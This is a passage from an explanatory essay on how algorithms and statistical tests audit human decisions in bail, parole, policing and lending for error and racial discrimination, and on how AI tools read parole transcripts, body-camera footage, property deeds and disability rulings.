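People may also disagree with a model because they have different priorities. A judge who detains 300 people instead of 150 may predict risk well but care more about missed hearings than about the harm of jail. Contraction therefore compares the judge and the model at the same release rate, so that the auditor doesn't mistake strictness for a lack of skill.

Economists use the term *omitted payoff bias* for the error of judging people by a goal narrower than their own. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicted missed hearings, but a judge might have detained some defendants to prevent violence, whatever the law said. The researchers therefore checked other outcomes and found that the model's choices would have reduced every category of crime, including violent crime. This addresses the concern that judges were also protecting public safety, but not the possibility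 that a judge released a risky defendant because she was the only person looking after her children.

In the parole study, about 1% of the men the board released after a conviction for second-degree murder were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those convicted of third-degree burglary. The board seems to have held murderers to a much stricter standard. Laqueur and Copus suspect that it wanted to punish them further, or feared bad publicity if one of them killed again. But they say they can't determine whether the board acted for these reasons or was just bad at judging risk.

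Laqueur and Copus tested one defence of the board, that it might have been trying to prevent murders in particular. Of the 4,168 men the board released, 21 were later arrested for murder. From the men whose later arrest records they could see, they chose the same number with the lowest predicted risk of violence and found 14 murder arrests. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that the board was especially good at preventing murders.

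### What an auditor has to assume

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that because an auditor can't see a judge's preferences or private information, any decision could be defended unless the auditor makes two assumptions. The paper then works out what the data can prove under those assumptions.

A judge who made the best use of all available information, including private information, would decide how much risk to accept, release every defendant below that level and detain every defendant above it. Any group of released defendants would then have a lower average risk than any group of detained defendants, so no released group should miss hearings at a higher rate than a detained group would have if released.

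The strict judge in the example fails this test. Suppose the 700 released defendants include 60 with a long history of missed hearings, and 27 of them, or 45%, miss another. The comparison with the lenient judge showed that at most 30% of the 100 low-risk detainees would have missed a hearing if released. Private information can't explain this gap, because any useful information would have lowered the rate among those released and raised it among those detained. If the judge had detained those 60 and released 60 of the 100 at random, the number of missed hearings would have fallen from 27 to at most 18, on average, with just as many people in jail.

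Rambachan calls this a misranking. A judge's decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs if and only if no released group's rate of missed hearings exceeds the upper limit on the rate for any detained group. The test uses an upper limit because nobody can observe the detained group's true rate. If the data contain no misranking, some combination of preferences and private information would explain all of the judge's decisions. This result applies to judges who dislike both jailing people who would have come back and releasing people who won't, however they weigh one against the other.

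One of the assumptions concerns how much risk a judge will accept before detaining someone. The judge might accept more risk from people with a history of missed hearings, perhaps because many of them are ill and jail would harm them more. In that case, the 45% would not be a mistake. If every recorded fact about a defendant can change how much risk the judge accepts, the auditor can never prove an error. The auditor therefore has to name some facts that affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much risk the judge will accept. Rambachan suggests choosing these facts based on earlier research or the law on what judges may consider, or repeating the analysis with different choices to see whether the answer changes.

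The other assumption limits how the detained defendants might have behaved. Without the lenient judge's cases for comparison, we could not rule out that all 100 would have missed their hearings and that the strict judge was right about every one. Here the limit comes from random assignment, which gives the judges similar defendants. The judges don't need to have the same preferences or notice the same things.

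Rambachan applied the test to New York City judges from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. The other judges may have made such mistakes too, because the estimate is a lower bound. The judges who failed the test responded too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants, and their mistakes were concentrated at those two extremes.

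The result is narrower than that of Kleinberg and colleagues but rests on weaker assumptions. Rambachan points out that because Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges and compared them with one model, they had to assume that the judges shared the same preferences and private information, and that the judges' preferences didn't depend on the defendant. Testing each judge separately avoids these assumptions, but it can detect only errors too large for any permitted preference to explain.

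Finding that a judge makes mistakes also does not show that an algorithm should replace the judge. In a 2022 draft of the article, Rambachan simulated handing decisions to an algorithm and scored the results by a weighted average of missed hearings and detentions. Letting the algorithm decide only the highest- and lowest-risk cases of the judges who had failed the test never did worse than the existing system and improved the worst-case score by up to 20%. Letting it decide all of their cases could lower that score by as much as 25%, depending on the weights. These judges may have had useful information in ordinary cases that the algorithm lacked.

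### Flagging a person instead of a decision

Rambachan's test can show that a judge makes mistakes without showing which decisions were wrong. It would show that the strict judge misranked two groups, but not which of the 100 detained defendants should have been released. Other audits are designed to flag people. For example, American police departments under court-supervised reform agreements often have to run *early intervention systems*, which use records to find officers at high risk of misconduct.

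In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) built such a model while helping the Chicago Police Department meet this requirement. They used 113,768 yearly records of officers from 2010 to 2018 to predict misconduct over the following two years. The records covered complaints, use of force, arrests, attendance and assignments. Officers in the top 1% of predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit misconduct on duty.

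Only 1.9% of all officers had on-duty misconduct on record in a two-year period, so a rate 6.7 times as high is still only about 13%. Roughly seven in eight of the officers with the highest scores would therefore have no such record two years later. Flagging the top 5%, about 600 officers, would also miss most on-duty misconduct, because they accounted for only about 22% of it.

A second reader can check a flagged decision by reading the file and questioning the judge, and may conclude that the decision was sound. A flag on an officer cannot be checked this way because it is a forecast, and the officer may not have done anything wrong yet. The department's response should therefore be reasonable even for an officer who would never have caused trouble. The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024), the research centre behind the study, accordingly presents the predictions as a way to decide where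 support and services would do the most good.

Stoddard and colleagues estimate that even a simple ranking of officers by past complaints would pay for itself if the department used it to assign training. They assume the training would reduce misconduct by 20%, in line with earlier research, and count the savings from fewer lawsuits and investigations. An unnecessary training course takes some of an officer's time. If the department used the same ranking to dismiss officers, most of those dismissed would lose their jobs over predicted misconduct that would never have appeared on their records.

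The records are a weak benchmark. Police misconduct usually enters the data only if somebody complains, and the main on-duty model counted a complaint only if investigators upheld it. Investigators upheld 3.1% of on-duty complaints between 2010 and 2018. According to an American Economic Association article on another Chicago study, the department dismissed more than half of all allegations because the person complaining wouldn't sign a sworn statement. These allegations predicted later misconduct as well as the others did. Some of the seven in eight flagged officers with clean records may therefore have behaved badly without anyone proving it.

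Complaints may also partly reflect how much work an officer does, since someone who makes many arrests has more chances to annoy people. Stoddard and colleagues found that common measures of activity, such as arrests and guns recovered, explained less than half of the variation in predicted on-duty risk. Most busy officers were not high-risk, although many high-risk officers were busy. They also found that a model trained on data from before 2016, when investigators upheld fewer complaints, still predicted misconduct in the better records kept afterwards. So the scores reflect real differences between officers, but they aren't enough to establish that any one officer has done wrong.

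### When disagreement counts as evidence

An auditor's model must first predict the outcome in question well in the cases where it disagrees with people. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) report that some algorithms built for the justice system were no more accurate than the judges they were supposed to correct. When such an algorithm disagrees with a judge, an auditor has no particular reason to side with the algorithm.

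The auditor also needs some evidence of what would have happened under the other choice. This can come from defendants released by a lenient judge, patients seen on a shift that orders many tests, or prisoners released when their sentences expire. If an institution decides every case the same way, the auditor has nothing to compare. A parole board that refuses all men convicted of murder may be right or wrong about them, and the auditor can't tell which from the board's own records.

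Even then, the finding depends on how well the auditor has established what the decision-maker was supposed to do. The case against the New York judges is stronger than the case against the parole board, partly because the law told the judges to consider only one risk but allowed the board to weigh punishment as well. An auditor should state the permitted goals before looking at the results and report whether the finding still holds if other goals count too.

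Audits that meet these conditions mostly support conclusions about groups, such as the 100 low-risk defendants whom the strict judge detained. Up to 30 of them might have missed a hearing if released, and the model can't identify which ones. For a single defendant, the disagreement is a reason to ask the judge for an explanation, and the judge may have a good one.

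## How can an algorithm detect discrimination in human decisions?

Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so comparing groups is a good way to find it. An auditor can show that police search Black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers without knowing which individual searches were wrong. But the two groups may differ in ways that matter to the officer and that nobody recorded. Researchers have developed several tests to deal with this, most of which need only arithmetic or a fairly simple statistical model. Machine learning helps mainly by estimating how risky each person was.

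### Too few controls and too many

The simplest test compares how often each group receives a decision. From 2008 to 2011, New York police frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Jung and colleagues used 2.2 million of these stops to demonstrate their method of measuring disparate impact. The raw gap in frisk rates, 13 to 14 percentage points, measures discrimination only if the groups were equally likely to be armed, because the law allows a frisk when an officer believes someone has a weapon.

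The usual next step is to control for other facts by comparing people whom the records describe in the same way. New York officers had to fill in a form after each stop, giving the place, the suspected crime and their reasons for suspicion. When Jung and colleagues controlled for everything on the form that officers knew before the frisk, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

An auditor who controls for too little may mistake a real difference in risk for discrimination. This is *omitted-variable bias*, and it often arises because the decision-maker had information that the auditor lacks. The opposite error is *included-variable bias*, in which controlling for too much hides discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company promoted only employees with a high school diploma, which ruled out many of its Black workers. The US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with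 doing the job well. If an auditor had compared only workers with the same education, much of the racial gap in promotions would have disappeared, because the company discriminated by requiring the diploma. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), an early version of the New York study, makes the same point about redlining, in which lenders avoid Black neighbourhoods. Controlling for the borrower's neighbourhood would hide this discrimination.

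The New York forms created a similar problem because officers could give "furtive movements" as a reason for a stop. This reason correlated with race but poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Controlling for it therefore makes some frisks look justified when the risk of a weapon doesn't justify them.

Jung and colleagues solve this problem by counting each fact only to the extent that it predicts a weapon. They trained a machine-learning model on frisks from 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate the risk that each of 1.2 million people stopped in the next two years was carrying a weapon. Among people with the same estimated risk, officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones. This gap is larger than the gap before adjusting for risk because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were, on average, more likely to be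 armed.

The model has the selective labels problem because it learned only from people whom officers had frisked. Officers may also have noticed things that the form left out. To see how much such omissions could matter, Jung and colleagues deleted the twenty items describing the circumstances of each stop and estimated the risks again. The estimates changed by 0.7 points on average, which is a lot when only 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon. Even if the original estimates were wrong by that much, the gap would still be at least 7.5 points. Unrecorded observations are also a weak defence, since whatever else the officers saw rarely led them to a weapon.

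### Comparing success rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how decisions turn out. If police find contraband less often when they search Black drivers than when they search white drivers, they may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. This comparison is called the *outcome test*, and the share of searches that find contraband is the *hit rate*. The test is popular because an auditor doesn't need to know everything the officer saw. It also uses only the results of searches that took place, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what drivers who weren't searched were carrying.

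*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) uses a simple example to show that the outcome test can fail even when the data are perfect. An officer searches anyone who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and the officer can easily tell the low-risk drivers from the high-risk ones.

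Suppose the officer stops 1,000 drivers from each group, and 100 in each group have the higher chance of carrying contraband. The officer searches only those 100 from each group and finds contraband on 75 white drivers and 50 Black drivers, so the hit rates are 75% and 50%. The outcome test suggests discrimination against Black drivers, but the officer applied the same 10% rule to everyone and searched the same number from each group.

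The mistake comes from using an average to infer a cut-off. Becker's reasoning works for marginal drivers, those the officer only just decided to search. If marginal drivers in one group have a lower hit rate, the officer has set a lower cut-off for that group. But the overall hit rate covers everyone the officer searched, and in this example they are all far above the cut-off. Researchers call this problem *infra-marginality*. An auditor could avoid it by looking only at marginal drivers, but the records don't show which drivers are marginal. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic research, calls identifying them the main obstacle to such tests.

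### Estimating the bar itself

Simoiu and colleagues developed the *threshold test* to estimate an officer's search threshold directly. The test assumes that an officer estimates each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches everyone whose chance is above the threshold. Within each group, these chances form a curve with a certain average and spread. The search rate is the share of drivers above the threshold, and the hit rate is their average chance of carrying contraband. The test infers the curve and the threshold from these two rates.

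Search rates and hit rates aren't enough to detect discrimination. Suppose police search 71% of the drivers they stop from group A and 64% from group B, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Group A seems to face discrimination by both measures, and it would if officers searched group A drivers who seemed at least 30% likely to have contraband and group B drivers who seemed at least 35% likely. But thresholds of 30% for group A and 25% for group B, which discriminate against group B, could produce the same four figures if officers found it easier to tell guilty drivers from innocent ones in group B.

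To choose between such explanations, Simoiu and colleagues compared many police departments and assumed that the groups' curves differ in much the same way in each. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. With four racial groups, this gave them 800 search and hit rates from which to estimate the unknown quantities. The assumption reduced the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606.

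| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers are close, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is about half that for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the hit rate alone suggests discrimination, but the threshold is nearly the same as for white drivers.

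In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test produced opposite results. Police searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. The outcome test treats the lower hit rate for white drivers as a sign of bias against them. The threshold test estimated that officers searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, but white drivers only when it was at least 9%, which indicates bias against Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that more of the Black drivers had contraband in plain view, which would raise their hit rate without changing the search threshold. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband.

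This explanation is plausible, but Simoiu and colleagues accept that it is hard to be sure which test is right about Raleigh. Nobody can observe the curves, and assuming a different shape could change the estimated thresholds.

### Requiring two signs of discrimination

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) propose a test that doesn't require estimating the curves. The test indicates discrimination against a group only if officers search its members more often and those searches turn up contraband less often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive. The officer with the 10% rule searched both groups equally often, so the test would not have indicated discrimination.

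Loans illustrate their proof. Suppose a bank lends to women less often than to men, and the women who get loans repay more often. Suppose also that the bank holds women to the same standard as men, or an easier one. If women were generally the safer borrowers, they would then get loans more often than men. If men were generally safer, the men who got loans would repay more often than the women. Neither is the case, so the bank must be holding women to a stricter standard.

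This argument works only if one group is consistently safer to lend to. If all applicants are ranked from least to most likely to repay, the share of women must either keep rising or keep falling along the ranking. Statisticians call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. It fails if women are more common at both ends of the ranking than in the middle, which can happen when the bank finds it easier to judge women than men.

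When the assumption fails, the test can wrongly show discrimination by a fair bank. In a 2024 draft of the article, Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and their repayment rates are 62% and 67%. The second group gets fewer loans and repays more often, although the bank treats everyone alike. The error would be even worse for groups A and B in the earlier example, because the test would show discrimination against the wrong group.

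How often such cases occur therefore matters. Simoiu and colleagues call the example of groups A and B quite ordinary. For instance, innocent drivers who expect the police to discriminate against them may act as nervously as guilty ones, which would make their group harder to judge. But Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. When they simulated fair and unfair decisions using these data, the test was often inconclusive but almost never wrong. This is good evidence for the test, but the risk estimates came from recorded facts. If officers judge one group more accurately because of something they see at the roadside and never write down, these checks could miss it.

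Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have indicated discrimination against white people in about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel consider that implausible because so much earlier research suggests the opposite. The proof is a better reason to prefer their test, since an auditor shouldn't choose a method because it gives the expected answer.

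A police department could run this test in a spreadsheet, because the test needs only each group's search rate and hit rate. But it doesn't measure how much discrimination there is. It also tends to miss moderate discrimination when the groups differ greatly in risk, because the riskier group may then have both the higher search rate and the higher hit rate.

### When the group is an accurate clue

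An inconclusive result can also hide a different kind of discrimination. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) used Gaebler and Goel's test to audit ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers there score each paper, and when the scores leave the outcome open, a senior researcher called an area chair decides. Among 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025, area chairs were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept papers without an author from a top-25 institution than papers with such an author and the same scores.

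Discrimination is easier to test for at conferences than in courts, because a rejected paper can still succeed elsewhere. If the chairs set a higher bar for authors from less famous institutions, those authors' accepted papers should do better than other accepted papers, and their rejected papers better than other rejected ones. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the papers' later citations, their novelty and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared. Across 27 comparisons by authors' institution, country and gender, they found no reliable sign of a higher bar.

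The researchers don't conclude that the chairs were fair. Authors' names are hidden during review, but many authors post their papers online before the decision. The acceptance gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors the chairs could have identified this way, and 0.2 points for the rest. One explanation is that the chairs treated a famous institution as a sign of quality, which anonymous review exists to prevent. If the sign was accurate, the papers' later success would show nothing unusual. Prestige may also attract citations, which would make papers from famous institutions look better than they are.

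Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when a decision-maker uses a person's group as a clue to something else, and *taste-based discrimination* when the decision-maker sets a different bar for each group. For example, an officer might search any driver who seems more than 10% likely to be carrying contraband. The officer stops two drivers who behave identically but, based on past searches, puts the chance at 11% for the Black driver and 9% for the white driver, and so searches only the Black driver. Even a perfect test for different thresholds would not detect this, because the threshold is the same for both drivers. But as Simoiu and colleagues point out, American law forbids officers to use race in this way, except in limited circumstances such as following a specific description of a suspect.

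### Comparing people who would behave the same way

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) developed a method that can detect both kinds of discrimination. They test whether judges release white and Black defendants at different rates when the defendants would behave the same way after release, meaning whether they would miss a court hearing or be arrested again before the case ends. They use the random assignment of cases to judges to account for detained defendants, whose behavior after release can't be observed.

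Suppose a judge hears the cases of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants. The judge releases 710 of the white defendants, and 150 of them commit misconduct. The judge also releases 580 of the Black defendants, and 160 of them commit misconduct. The raw gap in release rates is 13 points. The misconduct rate among those released is 21% for white defendants and 28% for Black defendants, so the outcome test would suggest that the judge favoured Black defendants.

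Now suppose the auditor learns that 300 of the white defendants and 400 of the Black defendants would have committed misconduct if the judge had released everyone. Then 700 white defendants would have behaved well, and the judge released 560 of them, or 80%. Of the 600 Black defendants who would have behaved well, the judge released 420, or 70%. Among those who would have committed misconduct, the judge released 50% of the white defendants and 40% of the Black ones. So the release rate was 10 points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants who would have behaved the same way. The remaining 3 points of the raw gap come from the difference in risk.

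The totals of 300 and 400 have to come from other judges. A judge who released everyone would reveal them directly, since random assignment gives every judge similar defendants. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

Arnold and colleagues studied 595,186 cases that came before 268 New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. Among cases from the same court and period, the judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The researchers estimated that about 35% of white defendants and 44% of Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released. After they accounted for this difference, 4.2 points, or 62% of the gap, remained. They call this remainder disparate impact and estimate that 87%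 of the judges contributed to it.

The result depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. Arnold and colleagues tried other ways of extending it, such as a straight line, which raised the estimate to 5.4 points. They also calculated a range without extending the trend, using judges who released around 90% of defendants, and found that the answer had to lie between 4 and 7 points. Assuming the estimate for white defendants is right, about 52% of Black defendants would have to be likely to commit misconduct for there to be no discrimination. The finding that judges discriminated is therefore more certain than the 62% figure.

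Arnold and colleagues also looked for the causes, using a more detailed model of how judges make decisions. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. An audit that looked only for different thresholds would have missed part of the problem.

### Choosing a definition

An auditor has to choose a definition of discrimination before choosing a test. A judge might never consider race but detain everyone with three earlier arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, this rule will keep more Black defendants in jail than white defendants who would behave equally well. An auditor who controls for earlier arrests will find that the judge treated everyone alike. Arnold and colleagues' method counts the difference as disparate impact, because it compares defendants who would behave the same way, without controlling for their records. When they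 did control for criminal history and the type of charge, their estimate fell from 4.2 percentage points to 3.5.

Both auditors have done the statistics correctly. The first comparison is more suitable for finding out whether the judge treats people with the same record differently because of race, and the second for finding out whether the judge's decisions place an unjustified burden on Black defendants. A court would also want to know whether another rule could achieve the same aim with less harm, so Arnold and colleagues say their statistics might not be enough to win a disparate impact case.

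To test for disparate treatment, an auditor would ideally change a person's race and keep everything else the same. Gera and Pierson (2025), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, came close to this by comparing repeat police stops of the same drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas. They found 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. Officers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they recorded the driver as Hispanic, a large difference given that they searched these drivers in only 1.7% of stops. The difference remained when Gera and Pierson controlled for the officer, place and time. But drivers whom officers see sometimes as white and sometimes as Hispanic may not be typical, so the figure may not apply to others.

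Even a clear definition of discrimination may not settle every case. In New York, police frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black ones, but they frisked high-risk Black pedestrians more often than high-risk Hispanic ones. Which group fared worse depends on how much weight the auditor gives each level of risk, and Jung and colleagues say there is not yet a legal rule for choosing those weights.

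All of these tests examine one decision and take the earlier ones as given. Arnold and colleagues stress that their estimates of misconduct may reflect discrimination elsewhere, such as heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants again after release, the method will overstate their risk and probably understate the discrimination in bail. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), a study of language models that prepare evidence for claims under California's Racial Justice Act, describes a similar problem with sentencing. Other officials decide whom to stop, arrest and charge before a judge passes sentence, so comparing the people who reach sentencing leaves out those whom a prosecutor chose not to charge.

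### What the numbers leave out about motive

A test can show that a bank holds two groups to different standards without showing that anyone meant to. Gaebler and Goel give the example of a bank that requires the same predicted chance of repayment from everyone but consistently underestimates that chance for one group. Its managers may believe that they treat all applicants equally, but in practice they hold that group to a higher standard. The lending figures would look the same if they had done it out of hostility.

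Such figures rarely prove the intent that a claim of disparate treatment requires, but they can support the claim. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal court heard evidence similar to the 3 or 4 point gap that remained when Jung and colleagues controlled for everything on the forms. The court ruled that the police department had carried out its stops with racial animus.

An auditor could therefore tell a police chief that officers search Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, and perhaps how large the difference is. The chief would need to know why before deciding what to do, because retraining may help officers who misjudge risk but do little about hostile ones. To find out, someone would have to question the officers or read what they wrote about their searches.

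## What can AI find by reading an institution's records?

Institutions often keep written or recorded explanations of their decisions, such as judges' reasons and transcripts of parole hearings. This material may contain facts missing from an official database, but until recently an auditor had to pay people to read it. The statistics in *McCleskey v. Kemp* came from facts that the legal scholar David Baldus and others gathered by hand from thousands of death penalty records. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) takes that work as a model and argues that language software now lets an auditor examine every decision instead of a sample.

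### From a transcript to a flag

Bell and colleagues began with parole in California. Under state law, the parole board must normally release eligible prisoners and may refuse only those who pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. In 2019 it scheduled 6,061 hearings and granted parole in 1,184. A commissioner and a deputy spend most of a hearing questioning the prisoner about the crime, conduct in prison and plans for release. They deliberate in private, but the hearing transcripts are public. Laqueur and Venancio had already used software to analyse more than 8,000 transcripts from 2011 to 2014 in *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*.

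The Recon Approach examines how commissioners made their past decisions and doesn't try to predict what prisoners will do after release. Bell and colleagues intend it for people who oversee the board or want to reform it, such as legislators, journalists and lawyers preparing appeals, and not for the commissioners themselves. Its two stages are *reconnaissance*, which looks for patterns across all the hearings, and *reconsideration*, which looks for individual decisions that seem out of line with the rest.

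The work starts with collecting the records. *Project Recon* (Hong, 2023) used 35,105 transcripts of hearings held between 2007 and 2019 for prisoners serving life sentences. The transcripts total about five million pages, or roughly 140 pages per hearing. The researchers had to go to court for public records they needed, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

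A program then turns each transcript into one row of a table. The columns might give the crime, the years served, the number of rehabilitation courses completed and the board's decision. Some of these facts appear on the title page. Others are scattered through the conversation. For example, a prisoner may mention a job offer early in the hearing and admit an hour later that it has lapsed.

People have to check a sample by hand, because a program can fill in every cell of the table and still get many wrong. Hong's team labelled 688 hearings and measured how often two readers agreed about the same hearing, since a program can't be reliably right about a fact that careful readers dispute. Hong left some facts out of the analysis because the labels weren't reliable enough.

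In their 2021 paper *Learning from Limited Labels for Long Legal Dialogue*, Hong, Derek Chong and Christopher Manning tested how well software could extract four facts from the transcripts. They used the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of the program's reports that are right) and *recall* (the share of the true cases that it finds). If 100 prisoners have a job offer and the program reports 100 offers, 85 of them real, then precision and recall are both 85% and the F1 score is 0.85. Earlier methods had scored between 0.41 and 0.63 on the four facts. The new method, which used hand-written rules to find the relevant passages and a language model to interpret them, scored between 0.83 and 0.89. Newer models can take in a whole transcript at once and would probably do better, but an auditor would still need hand-labelled hearings to check.

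Once the table is complete, the auditor can estimate patterns. Hong used regression, a statistical method that controls for the other recorded facts. Random extraction errors usually make a fact seem less important than it is. Errors that are more common for one group are worse, because they can create a false difference between groups. For example, a program might more often misread the answers of prisoners who speak through an interpreter. One safeguard is to repeat the analysis using only the hand-labelled hearings, as Hong did with the 688.

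The last step is to flag cases for someone to read. Bell and colleagues suggest finding each hearing's *nearest neighbours*, the hearings most like it on a chosen set of facts. Suppose a man has served 25 years for a murder he committed at 19 and has had no disciplinary trouble for a decade. If the board released 18 of the 20 prisoners most like him but refused him, the program flags his case.

Extraction errors do more harm here than in the search for patterns. If a program gets each fact right 87% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five of five facts right in only about half of the hearings. A pattern across 35,000 hearings may still be detectable despite these errors. But a man may be on the list only because the program missed a fight he had last year, so the reader should check the facts before questioning the commissioner's judgment.

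### What decided the parole hearings

Hong found that several factors outside a prisoner's control, including who the commissioner was, helped explain the result even after accounting for the facts of the case. Hong compared the grant rates of 52 commissioners with the range that chance would produce, and found that they differed widely in how punitive they were. This resembles the noise among the insurance underwriters, except that it affects how long people stay in prison. Differences among the prisoners can't easily explain this variation, unless some commissioners regularly get harder cases in ways that the transcripts don't reveal.

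Race affected the outcome of hearings partly through lawyers. Some prisoners hire their own lawyer and others have one appointed. Hong found racial disparities in the quality of prisoners' legal representation and in how much of a voice they had in the hearing, and both predicted the outcome. An auditor who looked only at crimes and prison records would have missed this, because databases don't record how well a lawyer performed.

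These findings don't prove that a better lawyer would have won any particular prisoner's release. A prisoner whose family can pay for a lawyer may also have a home to go to, and the table may record that support poorly. The commissioners also had private information, including confidential material in some hearings. Hong ran one version of the analysis without those hearings, but no transcript records everything a commissioner noticed about a prisoner's manner.

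Reconsideration is much less developed. Hong's empirical chapters cover extraction, patterns in the decisions and the language of lawyers, and none follows a flagged case back to the board. As far as is publicly known, no prisoner's decision has been reopened because of the program. The governor's office reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of refusals, so a list of the most unusual refusals would help a reviewer with little time choose which ones to read.

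Bell and colleagues say the most fundamental objection is that the approach could perpetuate the existing system's injustices. The nearest-neighbour method uses the board's usual practice as the benchmark. If the board wrongly refuses nearly everyone who has an appointed lawyer, another such refusal won't look odd, and the program may instead flag the rare release. Leaving the type of lawyer out of the comparison is a partial remedy, because it avoids included-variable bias and makes these refusals stand out. But the auditor would first need to suspect that the type of lawyer affects decisions, which is a good reason to do the reconnaissance before flagging anyone.

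The board decides what to do with such a list. According to Bell and colleagues, one board might use it to reverse thousands of refusals and another only a handful, and both could boast of using the latest technology to treat like cases alike. The same researchers' policy brief for Stanford HAI, *A New Direction for Machine Learning in Criminal Law* (2021), describes reconsideration as "still a decision".

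### How police officers speak to drivers

Researchers had already used language in a similar way to study the police. In 2017 the linguist Rob Voigt and colleagues published an analysis of body-camera footage from 981 traffic stops in Oakland, California, in April 2014. They asked people to rate a sample of the officers' remarks for respectfulness, without telling the raters the driver's race. They then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from features such as apologies, thanks and forms of address, and applied the model to more than 36,000 remarks by 245 officers.

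White drivers were 57% more likely than Black drivers to hear a remark from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth. The gap remained after controlling for the officer's race, the seriousness of the offence, and the place and result of the stop. This is strong evidence of a difference in treatment that search rates and hit rates can't measure, since many of these stops would look identical in a police database.

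The officers might have been responding to how the drivers spoke to them. A 2023 study by Eugenia Rho and colleagues helps with this problem by looking at the start of the conversation, when the driver has had little chance to provoke anyone. They examined stops of Black drivers and found that an officer's first 45 words helped to predict whether the stop would end in a search, handcuffs or an arrest. In the stops that escalated, officers were more likely to begin with an order and less likely to give a reason for the stop. However, the officer may already know something about the car or the driver that explains both the order and the arrest.

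Footage can also show whether a remedy works. In 2024 Nicholas Camp, Voigt and colleagues compared Oakland stops before and after officers took a course on treating drivers respectfully. After the course, officers more often explained the stop, offered reassurance and expressed concern for the driver's safety. These are specific habits that a trainer can work on, unlike a gap in search rates.

### Deeds and draft rulings

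Old property deeds are easier for software to read than conversation. Many American deeds contain racial covenants, clauses that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The US Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948, but they remain in the records. A 2021 California law requires counties to find and strike them. Santa Clara County has more than 24 million deed documents, too many for its staff to read.

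Faiz Surani, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University worked with the county and published their results in 2024. They trained a language model on examples of covenants and ran it on about 5.2 million pages, where it found about 7,500 covenants. On test pages, it detected more than 99% of the covenants with almost no false positives. The researchers estimated that it saved 86,500 hours of work. County lawyers still review each clause before the county strikes it.

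The model did so well partly because covenants are easy to identify. A covenant usually sits on one page, in legal wording that developers copied from deed to deed, and two people who read it will nearly always agree on what it is. The researchers also mapped the covenants they found. They estimated that by 1950 covenants applied to one in four properties in the county, and that a small number of developers were responsible for a disproportionate share, a pattern that can't be seen in any single deed.

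The US Social Security Administration uses software to look for errors in its judges' rulings on whether people who say they can't work are entitled to disability benefits. These rulings often run to many pages. *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report on AI in federal agencies by David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho and colleagues, describes the program, called Insight, which checks the text for about 30 kinds of possible error. It can flag a citation to a rule that doesn't exist, or a conclusion that someone can do a job whose demands exceed the person's limits as described earlier in the same ruling. Staff who review appeals began using Insight in 2017, and hearing offices could later use it on drafts.

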